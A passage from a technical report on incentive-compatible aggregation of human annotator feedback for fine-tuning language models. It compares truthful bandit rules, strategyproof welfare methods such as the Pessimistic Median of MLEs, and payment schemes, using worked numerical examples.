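The usual way to fill in the missing losses is importance weighting. The provider divides the loss it observes by the probability of observing it, and records zero for every other annotator. If it asks Ines 90% of the time and Jack 10% of the time, it divides Ines's loss by 0.9 when it asks her and Jack's by 0.1 when it asks him (derived here).

| | Chance of being asked | True loss | Estimate when asked | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
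|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Jack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both estimates are right on average, but Jack's is either 0 or 2 and never close to 0.2. About 12% of the time, the provider asks him in eight or more of 50 rounds instead of the expected five, so his total estimated loss exceeds Ines's and he looks like the worse annotator. If his chance of being asked fell to 1%, his estimate would be 20 whenever the provider asked him. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the annotators the provider asks least often.

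Large estimates also increase the incentive to exaggerate. EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, multiplies a weight by $e^{-\eta \hat L}$, where $\hat L$ is the estimated loss. Hao and Duan prove that EXP3 isn't truthful. Dividing the loss by the annotator's chance of being asked has the same effect on the annotator as dividing the learning rate by that chance. With one pair per round and a learning rate of 0.05, an annotator with a belief of 0.7 who wants more weight would report 0.704 under Hedge. Under EXP3 they would report 0.81 if their chance of being asked is 5%, and almost 1 if it is 1% (derived here).

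### WSU-UX and its limit

Freeman and colleagues adapted their truthful rule for shares, WSU, to this setting by adding uniform exploration, and called the result WSU-UX. A fraction $\gamma$ of the provider's choices are completely random, so annotator $i$ with share $s_i$ has a chance $q_i$ of being asked:

$$q_i = (1-\gamma)\,s_i + \frac{\gamma}{N}$$

After the outcome, the provider applies the WSU update with step size $\alpha$, using the estimated losses in place of the real ones.

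Suppose Ines's share is 90% and Jack's is 10%, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The provider asks Ines with probability 0.82 and Jack with probability 0.18. With the same losses as before, Jack's share falls to 9.5% if the provider asks him and rises to 10.2% if it asks Ines. On average, his share rises very slightly, as it should, because he is the better annotator (derived here).

An annotator can't change their chance of being asked in the current round, so honesty still gives them the best chance of being asked in the next one. But the update reduces a share linearly as the estimated loss grows, so a large estimate can make the share negative. Without the random choices, for example, an annotator with a 1% share and a loss of 1 would have an estimated loss of 100, which would push their share below zero. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by requiring $\gamma$ to be at least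 $2\alpha N$.

Their limit on the regret is

$$\gamma T + \frac{\alpha N T}{\gamma} + \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + 2\alpha N T$$

The first term comes from asking at random, the second from the variance of the estimates, and the third from learning slowly. With the best choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the limit becomes $2(4T)^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$.

Mortazavi and colleagues proved that no choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ can reduce the worst-case regret of WSU-UX below order $T^{2/3}$. In the main case of their proof, one of two annotators is completely wrong for the first 1% of the rounds and exactly right afterwards, while the other does the reverse. The first annotator is by far the better one overall, but soon has such a small share that the provider asks them almost only at random. Their estimated losses are then huge, and the provider needs many rounds to restore their share. For long enough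 runs, the regret is at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha} + \frac{c_2\,\alpha N T}{\gamma} + c_3\,\gamma T$$

for some positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. If the three terms are multiplied together, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ cancel and leave a constant times $NT^2$. Three positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so this sum can't be smaller than order $T^{2/3}$.

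The result applies only to WSU-UX under an extreme pattern of errors. In Freeman and colleagues' experiments, WSU-UX did about as well as EXP3, which has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ when annotators are honest.

### Better rules for the next round

Zimmert and Marinov (2024) showed in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that a small change to WSU-UX avoids this limit. Before dividing a loss by $q_i$, the provider multiplies it by $1 - \alpha/q_i$. In the example, this lowers Jack's estimate from 1.11 to 0.80 but Ines's only from 0.37 to 0.34 (derived here).

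The correction works because WSU is a linear approximation to Hedge. When an estimated loss is large, WSU cuts an annotator's share by much more than Hedge's exponential update would. Rarely asked annotators, whose estimated losses can be large, therefore lose too much, and the correction reduces the penalty most for them. In the regret proof, it cancels the variance term that raises the regret, which falls to order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. The rule stays truthful because the correction doesn't depend on the annotator's report.

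A provider using this rule should check the value of $\gamma$, because the theorem sets it to $\alpha N/2$ but the proof relies on Freeman and colleagues' condition that it be at least $2\alpha N$. The theorem's value looks like a slip, since using $2\alpha N$ instead changes only the constant in the bound (derived here).

Zimmert and Marinov's second rule, LB-Prod, avoids dividing by the chance of being asked. The provider reduces the asked annotator's share in proportion to their actual loss, then redistributes that amount across the whole panel in proportion to the square of each annotator's share. Frequently asked annotators lose share more often, but they also get more back. With $\alpha = 0.05$, Jack's share falls from 10% to 9.9% when the provider asks him, a fifth of the drop under WSU-UX (derived here). LB-Prod's regret is of order $\sqrt{TN\ln T}$. A third rule has regret of order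 $\sqrt{TN}$ in the worst case and only $\ln T$ when the losses come from a fixed distribution in which one annotator is clearly best.

These results show that truthfulness alone doesn't require regret of order $T^{2/3}$, but they apply only to annotators who want to be asked in the next round.

### Test rounds for annotators who plan ahead

For annotators who care about any later round, Komiyama and colleagues adapted their penalty lottery, FPL-ELF, to one report per round. The new rule, FPL-ELF-ε, separates testing from use:

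1. With probability $\varepsilon = (N/T)^{1/3}$, the provider holds a test round. It asks an annotator at random and records their loss.
2. Otherwise it redraws the penalties for all past test rounds, with the same odds as in FPL-ELF but only for the annotator it asked in each.
3. It asks the annotator with the fewest penalties, and doesn't use this report to judge them.

With five annotators and 1,000 rounds, about 171 rounds are tests, or 34 per annotator. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\ln T$. Komiyama and colleagues say this was the first rule using one report per round, among both exactly and approximately truthful rules, whose regret per round approaches zero when annotators plan ahead.

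Annotators must not know whether the current round is a test. A report in an ordinary round has no effect on their future, so anyone who could recognise such a round would lose nothing by lying. The proof does allow them to know which past rounds were tests. Even when the test is hidden, a leading annotator has only a weak incentive to report truthfully. If the provider asks her in 40% of ordinary rounds, only about 9% of the requests she gets are tests (derived here), so a modest wish to change the model could outweigh that incentive.

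### Hao and Duan's mixed-selection mechanism

Hao and Duan's 2026 paper claims regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for annotators who add up their expected weight over all rounds. Each annotator has a credit $c_i$ and a weight $w_i$, both of which start at 1. In each round, the provider does the following:

1. It asks one annotator, choosing $i$ with probability $q_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$, and trains on that person's reports alone.
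2. When it learns the outcomes, it multiplies $c_i$ by $1 - \alpha\,\frac{L_i}{q_i}\big(1-\frac{\alpha}{q_i}\big)$.
3. It sets $w_i = (1-\beta)\,c_i + \beta$ and leaves everyone else's credit and weight unchanged.

The constant $\beta$ stops any weight from falling to zero, and the factor $1-\alpha/q_i$ has the same form as Zimmert and Marinov's correction. Hao and Duan set

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{7NT}}, \qquad \beta = 2\alpha N$$

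With two annotators and 1,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is 0.007 and $\beta$ is 0.028. If the provider asks Ines first and her loss is 0.3, her weight falls to 0.996 and her chance of being asked in the next round falls from 50% to 49.9% (derived here).

An honest report maximizes an annotator's expected weight in the next round, as under Hao and Duan's rule for full panels, but it doesn't exactly maximize the chance of being asked. The distortion is negligible. With a belief of 0.7, Ines would report 0.699 in the first round to maximize that chance (derived here).

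In the synthetic experiment, Hao and Duan used the same five annotators as before. After 2,500 rounds, the chance of asking the best annotator was close to 0.8, compared with over 0.9 after 500 rounds when everyone reported. With 50 annotators, regret per round fell towards zero under mixed selection but not under EM, the median or EXP3. In this comparison, the median used ten annotators' reports per round.

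The researchers also repeated the radio-channel experiment with GPT-2, using one sensor per round (three for the median). Mixed selection again had the highest win-rate, but probably not because it found the best sensor. With five sensors and 20 rounds, the provider asks each sensor about four times. If the best sensor is always right and the others have a loss of 0.25, its chance of being asked rises only from 20% to about 22% (derived here). The result may depend more on how the other sensors misreported under the other rules. For 15 or 25 sensors, the formula gives a $\beta$ greater than 1, which the rule doesn't allow, so the researchers must have used other settings they don't report.

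The regret proof has a more serious problem. Near the end, it replaces $1/N$ with $2\beta/N$ in an upper bound, on the grounds that $\beta$ is at most one half. But this makes $2\beta/N$ at most $1/N$, so the replacement isn't valid. Without it, the bound contains a term that can be as large as $T$.

The mechanism can also fail over a long run, because credits only fall and the provider never rescales them. Once every annotator's credit is far below $\beta$, all the weights are close to $\beta$ and the provider chooses whom to ask almost at random. The next table gives the chance that the provider asks the better of two annotators at the end of a run if their losses are always 0.1 and 0.3. These values are derived here using the average rate at which credits fall.

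| Planned rounds | Chance of asking the better annotator at the end |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

In this example, regret eventually grows in proportion to $T$. The same happens on any panel where the best annotator's average loss stays above zero and the others do worse. This is normal, since few annotators can be certain of every outcome. The experiment couldn't show this growth because its best annotator had a loss of only about 0.003, so the growth would take more than 100 million rounds to appear.

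The provider can prevent the drift by dividing each credit by the total before mixing in the random choices, so that $q_i = (1-\beta)\,c_i/\sum_j c_j + \beta/N$. With this change, the rest of the proof gives regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ if annotators report honestly (derived here).

### Comparing the rates

The table compares the rules for five annotators and 1,000 rounds, using values derived here from the published formulas. The fourth column ignores constants, and the last includes them.

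| Rule | What annotators want | Regret rate | Rate for $T=1{,}000$, $N=5$ | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSU-UX | To be asked next round | $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$ | 200 | 1,010 |
| WSU-UX with the correction | To be asked next round | $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ | 90 | 440 |
| LB-Prod | To be asked next round | $\sqrt{TN\ln T}$ | 186 | 567 |
| FPL-ELF-ε | To be asked in any later rounds | $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\ln T$ | 1,181 | Constant not given |
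| Mixed selection | Most weight over all rounds | $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ (claimed) | 90 | 475 (not established) |

For 1,000 rounds, ignoring all other factors in the limits, $T^{2/3}$ is 100 and $\sqrt{T}$ is about 32, or 0.1 and 0.03 per round. A rule of order $T^{2/3}$ would need about 32,000 rounds to get down to 0.03 per round. But a provider that always used 0.5 would lose only 250 over 1,000 rounds, which is less than any of the limits in the last column, so the proofs are little help in choosing a rule for a run of this length.

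### Whether planning ahead rules out order $\sqrt{T}$

Hao and Duan's claim seems to conflict with Komiyama and colleagues, who write in their introduction that they believe no truthful rule can improve on $T^{2/3}$ with one report per round. Later in the paper, they say it is unclear whether this rate can be improved. Their formal conjecture covers only the case where everyone reports, so a rule of order $\sqrt{T}$ with one report per round would contradict what they suspect but no theorem.

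In both papers the provider sees one annotator's reports and then the outcomes, so the papers differ in what annotators want. Komiyama and colleagues require honesty to give an annotator the best chance of being asked in every later round, assuming that annotators see no connection between rounds. Hao and Duan's annotators care about the sum of their own weights, whatever happens to anyone else's. A valid proof that honesty is best for that goal wouldn't show that it is best for annotators who want to be asked.

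The repaired mechanism doesn't settle it either. For an annotator with loss $L$, the expected factor on the credit in a round is

$$1 - \alpha L\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{q}\right)$$

where $q$ is their chance of being asked. A report changes that chance in later rounds, and so slightly changes the later factors. Hao and Duan's truthfulness proof overlooks this effect, which means that honesty is exactly optimal only for the next round's weight. Without the correction $1-\alpha/q$, the factor is simply $1-\alpha L$. Honesty is then exactly optimal for total credit over all rounds, if the rounds are unrelated, but the variance problem returns and the same proof gives only order $T^{2/3}$ (derived here). This fits Komiyama and colleagues' suspicion but doesn't show that every rule faces the same choice.

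### Getting more information per round

Komiyama and colleagues show that a provider can reduce regret to order $\sqrt{TN}\ln T$ by also asking a second annotator, chosen at random, and using only that annotator's report to assign penalties. For five annotators and 1,000 rounds, this gives 488 instead of 1,181, before constants. The rule stays truthful for annotators who plan ahead, but the provider pays for twice as many reports.

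If a round has many pairs, the provider may not need to pay for extra reports. It can divide the pairs equally and at random among the annotators, so that each pair still gets one judgement and every annotator reports in every round. It then applies the ordinary WSU update to each annotator's average loss on their own pairs, and in training it weights each annotator's labels by their share. Honesty is still the best strategy for the next round, and the expected regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 80 for five annotators and 1,000 rounds (derived here). The provider has to assign the pairs itself, because annotators who chose their own could pick the easy ones. The harder bandit problem remains when each round has only one expensive question, as with the agency that pays a single forecaster.

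## When annotators want different things and no answer is correct

On questions of taste, a rule that rewards accuracy gives control of the model to the annotators who share the tastes of the customers whose choices the provider recorded. Low regret then no longer means that the model suits people, so the provider needs to look at social welfare, which is how much annotators value the model's behaviour on average.

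### Low regret with low welfare

Suppose Ines likes long answers, while Jack, Karim, Lena and Milo like short ones. Each assigns a value of 1 to a model that always uses their preferred style and 0 to a model that never does. All five honestly report their preference as 1 or 0. The provider scores them against the choices of customers who answer a follow-up question, and those customers happen to like long answers. The provider therefore always scores Ines as right and the other four as wrong.

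The values in the table come from the raw-weight rule with a step size of 0.1, assuming that the model writes long answers in proportion to the aggregate (derived here).

| Rounds completed | Ines's share | Regret per round so far | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | | 0.68 |
| 10 | 42% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Total regret levels off at about 8, so regret per round approaches zero. Welfare approaches 0.2, although a model that always wrote short answers would give 0.8.

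The other four annotators might instead try to gain weight by predicting the recorded choices. They would all report 1 for long answers, and the model would switch immediately. A rule that rewards honest predictions doesn't reveal what annotators themselves want.

A fair sample of customers wouldn't fully solve this, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how much the difference matters to the person choosing. Suppose the recorded customers side with the majority, but each of the four values short answers at only 0.1, while Ines needs long answers and values them at 1. The rule removes her influence and regret vanishes again, but welfare is 0.08 with short answers and would be 0.2 with long ones (derived here).

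Methods that estimate reliability without outcomes have a similar problem. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes such a method for data that include controversial and subjective topics, but assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference. For each possible true preference, the method estimates how often each annotator gives each label. If Ines consistently disagrees with the majority, such a method may estimate that she usually gives the wrong label, and count her vote for a response as evidence against it (derived here).

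### Annotators who care about the model

In their 2025 paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues drop the idea of a correct answer. They describe each response $a$ to a prompt $s$ by a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. Annotator $i$ has a taste $\theta_i$, with one number for each feature, and values the response at

$$r_i(s,a) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(s,a)\rangle$$

This means multiplying each feature by the annotator's number for it and adding up the results. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average value to annotator $i$ of the responses from model $\pi$. Social welfare with $k$ annotators is then

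$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi)$$

Each annotator labels $n$ pairs that the provider fixed in advance. An honest annotator's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a strategic annotator labels as if they had a different taste. A method is strategyproof if each annotator $i$ gets the highest expected $J_i$ by labelling according to their true taste, whatever labels the others submit.

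This measure of welfare is useful only if the annotators represent the people the model is meant to serve, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume they do. It also requires a common scale for strength of preference. With binary labels, the provider can infer strength only from how consistently an annotator chooses. An annotator who values one response 1 unit more than another chooses it 73% of the time. If the same annotator picks a fifth of their labels at random, the provider will estimate the difference at 0.78 units (derived here), so the measure treats careless annotators' preferences as weaker than they are.

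For the same reason, an annotator who always chooses the response they prefer seems to care far more than they actually do. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out annotators who change individual labels after drawing them honestly. They say that including these annotators would make it harder to distinguish manipulation from correcting noise.

### A false taste that ruins the result

The earlier example of brevity and warmth applies to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each person's taste and maximises the total. Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the value to the worst-off annotator, which gives annotators a reason to pretend to be badly off. Suppose Ines values only brevity, at 1 per unit, while Jack values brevity and warmth at 0.5 each. Response $a$ has half a unit of each quality, and $b$ has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. Honest labels lead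 to $a$, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, because $b$ is worth only 0.375 to Jack. If Ines pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, $a$ seems worth nothing to her. The provider then switches to $b$, and the true value to Ines rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

One annotator can also do much more damage, as in the worst case described earlier. The following numbers, calculated for this report, fit that construction. Response $a$ has 0.990 units of clarity. Response $b$ has 0.1 units of humour and 0.995 units of rhyme, which no annotator values. Ines values only humour, at 1, and the other four each value only clarity, at 0.25.

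| | Total value of $a$ | Total value of $b$ | Provider's choice | True social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 0.990 | 0.100 | $a$ | 0.198 |
| Ines pretends to value only rhyme, at 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | $b$ | 0.020 |

Her lie gains her 0.1 and destroys 90% of the welfare. It would also be hard to see in her labels, because she needs to choose $b$ over $a$ only 73% of the time, compared with about 52% if she were honest. With a tenth as much humour in $b$, the same lie would gain her 0.01 and destroy 99% of the welfare.

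The lie works because the others' tastes are weak. The method limits how strong a taste can be, in this case to 1, so Ines couldn't outweigh four people who each valued clarity at 1. A provider could prevent this lie by rescaling every estimated taste to the same overall strength. But rescaling doesn't prevent the lie in the earlier example, where the other annotator values only warmth. The response Ines wants still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50 (derived here). Rescaling also discards real differences in how much people care.

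### Why a strategyproof method can lose most of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond these two methods. With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can lose at least $(k-1)/k$ of the achievable welfare, however many labels it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which covers rules for choosing one winner from voters' rankings. If voters can have any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use randomness is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

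To apply the theorem, they turn a fine-tuning method into a voting rule. They give every response its own feature, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order. They then convert each ranking into a taste, with a value of 1 for the first choice, slightly less than 1 for the second and almost 0 for the rest. The winner is the response the method selects for these tastes. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the theorem, the rule must then be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

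Suppose Ines is the dictator in a panel of five. She ranks $A$ first and $B$ second, while the others rank $B$ first and $A$ last. The method picks $A$, which has an average value of 0.2, although $B$ has an average value of nearly 1. A method that can only ever pick $A$ or $B$ does even worse when all five annotators rank $C$ first and $D$ second, because $A$ and $B$ are then worth almost nothing to anybody.

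With $k$ annotators, the method's worst-case welfare is therefore at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, so the loss is at least 0.8 with five annotators and 0.95 with twenty. A dictator with ordinary tastes might do little harm, but adding annotators doesn't protect a provider that uses such a method, because each one makes the worst case worse.

The authors extend the proof to methods that choose by lottery, but the extension has a gap. In their example, the annotators have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. The authors claim that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules limited to two fixed responses, so the shared choice almost never wins. However, a provider could pick one annotator at random and toss a coin between that person's top two responses. Lying can only replace one of these with something the annotator likes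 less, so nobody gains from it. The shared choice wins half the time, and welfare with five annotators is about 0.6 instead of 0.2. This rule loses four fifths of the welfare if each annotator has two favourites of their own and the shared choice comes third. The theorem may therefore still be true for lotteries, but the proof needs a different example (derived here).

A related result applies to methods that produce a full ranking of the responses, as a reward model does. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that each annotator wants the final ranking to be as close as possible to their own. With four or more responses, no strategyproof method can treat all annotators alike and also adopt a ranking they all share. Lederer also shows that the ratio of a liar's benefit to an honest annotator's has no upper limit under rules that award points by rank,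 including the Borda count.

### What a median can achieve

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply under certain restrictions on annotators' preferences. For example, when Ines, Jack and Karim wanted the aggregate to be as close as possible to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, using the median gave 0.7, and none of them could gain by lying.

Honesty doesn't reduce welfare here either. The median's total distance from the three ideals is 0.30, compared with 0.33 for the average. When the choice is a point on a line, the median always minimizes total distance, according to *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026).

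This only holds if people like the aggregate less the further it is from their ideal. Suppose Ines liked 0.6 best but preferred 0.9 to 0.7, perhaps because she wanted a clear position if she couldn't get a cautious one. She could then gain by reporting 1, which would move the median to 0.9 (derived here).

When annotators have ideals for several qualities, the provider can take a separate median for each quality. This is still strategyproof if every annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own combination of ideals. With two qualities and an odd number of annotators, it also has the best worst-case total distance of any strategyproof method that treats annotators equally and doesn't use chance. Whether this holds for more than two qualities is unknown.

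### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method on these medians. Their annotators have no ideal amount of warmth or brevity, and want as much as possible of every feature they value. The method takes medians of their tastes, in four steps:

1. It computes the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each annotator's taste, which is the taste that makes their labels most probable.
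2. It draws a confidence set around each estimate, containing the tastes that are reasonably consistent with the labels. The set is narrower for features that varied a lot in the annotator's pairs.
3. It picks one taste from each set and takes the median of each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. It judges every possible model by the median in this set that makes the model look worst, and chooses the model with the best result.

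An example with one feature shows the effect of the last two steps (derived here). Suppose the estimates for warmth are 0.5 for Ines, 0.2 for Jack and −0.4 for Karim, each with a margin of error of 0.3. The median could then lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, so the provider can't tell whether the median annotator likes or dislikes warmth. The method keeps the model neutral, which is the safest choice. If the margin falls to 0.1, the median lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the method makes the model as warm as possible. That reduction takes about nine times as many labels.

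The proof of truthfulness assumes that the provider can set the level of each feature independently, so the possible combinations form a box, or hyperrectangle. The best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. With perfect estimates and an odd number of annotators, this is a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who agrees with the majority on a feature already has the best result, and one who disagrees cannot change the result with any report.

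Real features often involve trade-offs. In the earlier example, response $a$ has half a unit each of brevity and warmth, and response $b$ has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. The annotators now value the two features as follows (derived here).

| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 2 |
| Jack | 10 | 4 |
| Karim | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |

By these medians, $a$ is worth 4.5 and $b$ 3.75, so the provider picks $a$. If Ines pretends to value brevity at 10, the median for brevity rises to 10, and $b$ wins by 7.5 to 7. By her true values, the provider's choice is then worth 3.75 to her instead of 3.5. She can gain because the provider can't increase brevity without giving up warmth, so the size of a median matters as well as its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of models to future work.

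### What the guarantees mean

Even when the box assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the provider must estimate tastes from labels. In the warmth example with a margin of 0.3, Jack could label as if his taste were 0.6 instead of 0.2. The possible medians would then run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the method would make the model as warm as possible, as he wants.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by misreporting is

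$$\text{constant}\cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of labels per annotator halves this limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well the annotator's pairs cover everything a model could do. If none of Ines's pairs differ in warmth, the provider can't learn from her labels how she values it, and $\kappa_i$ has no upper limit. The pairs need to cover more than the best model's behavior, because a lie might lead the provider to a very different model.

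The "constant" also depends on how strong tastes can be. The proof's error bound includes a factor of about 5 when the largest possible value of a response is 1. When the largest value is 5, the factor is about 150, and the provider would need nearly 900 times as many labels for the same guarantee (derived here). People with strong tastes choose so consistently that their labels give little information about how strong those tastes are.

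A second result limits the welfare that the provider loses compared with the best model when annotators are honest:

$$\text{constant}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{constant}\cdot k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot(\text{coverage of the best model})$$

The same limit holds if each annotator follows a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever labels the other annotators submit. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such a strategy never reverses the sign of a taste and can only exaggerate its strength. Jack's lie is an example, and it increases welfare because the panel's average taste for warmth is 0.1.

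The second term is the loss from estimating tastes from a limited number of labels. Because of the factor $k$, a panel five times as large would need about 25 times as many labels from each annotator to keep this term constant. The real loss is probably much smaller, because the proof adds up the errors in all $k$ estimates, but the median of a feature can't move further than the largest single error. Using this fact removes the factor $k$, though it requires good coverage of every feature and may add a factor of $\sqrt d$ (derived here).

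The first term is the welfare lost by using the median instead of the average, since welfare depends on the average. It shrinks as the panel grows only if the median and average taste in the wider population are equal. The proof omits this condition, which fails when a minority cares a lot about something the rest mildly dislike. Suppose 30% of users value mentions of the Pell Grant at 1 and the others value them at −0.1. The average is 0.23 and the median is −0.1, so the method removes as many of these mentions as it can, however many annotators the provider hires (derived here).

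The method can even make every annotator worse off. Suppose Ines values brevity at 1, Jack values warmth at 1 and Karim values humour at 1, and each values the other two qualities at −0.01. The median is −0.01 for all three qualities, so the method minimises them all. If each quality can range from −1 to 1, everyone gets −0.98, whereas maximising all three would give them 0.98. None of them can prevent this by being the only one to lie (derived here).

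### A vote on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by considering a model that always chooses between two responses. The provider settles each question by a vote, such as majority rule. An annotator's total value is the sum of their values across all questions, and each vote affects only one question, so honest voting is the best strategy.

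The provider could also pick an annotator at random for each question and follow their choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a random dictatorship and show that a single model can match its average effect, either exactly or as closely as the provider wants. The provider must fix each annotator's chance of being picked in advance, because annotators could gain by lying if their labels affected those chances.

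Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Suppose four annotators each gain 0.1 from a response and the fifth loses 1. Under majority vote, the provider uses the response and the average value is −0.12. If a randomly chosen annotator decides, the expected average is −0.096, while not using the response would give zero (derived here). Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this second rule, called random dictatorship, can lose almost all the achievable welfare in cases like this.

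They also applied the rule to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In all four datasets, it lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers summarised the responses with 15 features. Some annotators in this dataset were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this was also true when the provider maximised total welfare. These calculations used estimated preferences, so they don't show whether people would vote honestly.

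Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary fine-tuning on pooled labels is strategyproof when the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training and annotators always choose the response they prefer. The trained model then has the same average effect as picking a random annotator for each question.

In the Borda example, Ines could help $B$ by labelling $C$ and $D$ as better than $A$, because the provider wanted only the highest-scoring response. Here the model must also choose between $A$ and $C$, and the same lie makes it choose $C$ more often, although she prefers $A$. The result is only approximate if annotators' honest labels are noisy. Someone who would honestly choose a response 73% of the time can make the model favour it more by choosing it every time (derived here).

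### When labels arrive in rounds

All the guarantees in this section assume the provider collects labels once. A provider could instead rerun the Pessimistic Median of MLEs every week on all the labels collected so far. If it collects the same number of new labels each week, the limit on what an annotator can gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of weeks. Its average over a year would be about a quarter of the first week's limit (derived here).

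But in online fine-tuning, labels can influence later pairs and therefore change $\kappa_i$, which this calculation assumes they don't. Suppose a few early lies lead the model to stop writing warm responses. Later pairs would then contain little information about warmth, so its confidence sets would remain wide, perhaps too wide for the method ever to restore warm responses.

Hao and Duan's rules for repeated rounds don't cover annotators who care about the model's behaviour. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) come closer to this case in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, which considers a planner who repeatedly divides a resource among people who care about their own allocation. For example, a grid operator might ask households to run their heating or washing machines at different times.

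The planner alternates between learning each household's costs from pairwise comparisons and using what it has learned. Landolt and colleagues allow households to change their strategy over time, and prove that the incentive to lie disappears in the long run and that regret grows at a rate of about $T^{2/3}$. Their method relies on payments and chooses comparisons for how much they reveal about costs, whereas in online fine-tuning the pairs also have to come from the latest model. No published method seems to handle repeated rounds without payments when annotators care about how the language model behaves.

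## Paying annotators for truthful feedback

A provider can use payments to make annotators honest, even when they care how the model behaves, by making a false report cost them more than they gain from it. However, the provider needs information to set the payments. It can score reports against the right answers if it learns some of them, or charge annotators for their influence if it knows how much each of them values different models. Without either kind of information, it can still reward annotators for agreeing with each other, provided it knows how their opinions are related.

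### Scoring reports against outcomes

Suppose the provider pays a fixed amount per pair, minus $b$ times the squared error once it learns the outcome. Squared error is proper, so annotators who care only about pay report their beliefs. Others also want to move the aggregate. Let $v$ be what it is worth to an annotator to raise the aggregate by one unit, and let the provider weight $N$ annotators equally. With belief $p$ and report $r$, the annotator's expected benefit, leaving out terms that don't depend on $r$, is

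$$\frac{v\,r}{N} - b\,(r-p)^2$$

This is highest when

$$r - p = \frac{v}{2bN}$$

With $v=2$, $N=10$ and $b=1$, the distortion is 0.1, so an annotator who believes 0.6 reports 0.7. Doubling the penalty halves the distortion, but no finite penalty removes it. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if the provider spreads the same money over them, because $b$ and $N$ enter the formula only as the product $bN$. The aggregate moves by 0.1 if all ten annotators want it higher, and by 0.01 if only one does (derived here).

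The same number matters for binary labels. An annotator who wants the second response but believes the first is better with probability $p$ gains $v/N$ by lying and expects to lose $b(2p-1)$. In the example, lying is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 0.6. Scoring therefore deters lying on clear pairs but not on close ones (derived here).

Scoring works better when annotators want an intermediate value. Ines, Jack and Karim wanted the aggregate at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and without payments their best reports were 0, 1 and 1. Suppose these targets are also their beliefs, and each annotator loses as much when the aggregate misses their target by some amount as when their own report misses it by the same amount. With payments, their equilibrium reports are then close to honest (derived here).

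| | Belief and target | Report without scoring | Report with scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.6 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Jack | 0.7 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Karim | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Aggregate | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.733 |

The remaining distortions cancel out here because each annotator distorts their feedback in proportion to their distance from the others. They wouldn't cancel if some annotators cared much more than others about the result.

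### Golden questions

A provider that never observes outcomes can mix in golden questions, whose answers it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who chooses how much effort to put in. In one version, the annotator judges each pair carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The provider can't see $\theta$, so it estimates it from $n$ golden questions and pays a bonus on top of a base salary if the estimate passes a test.

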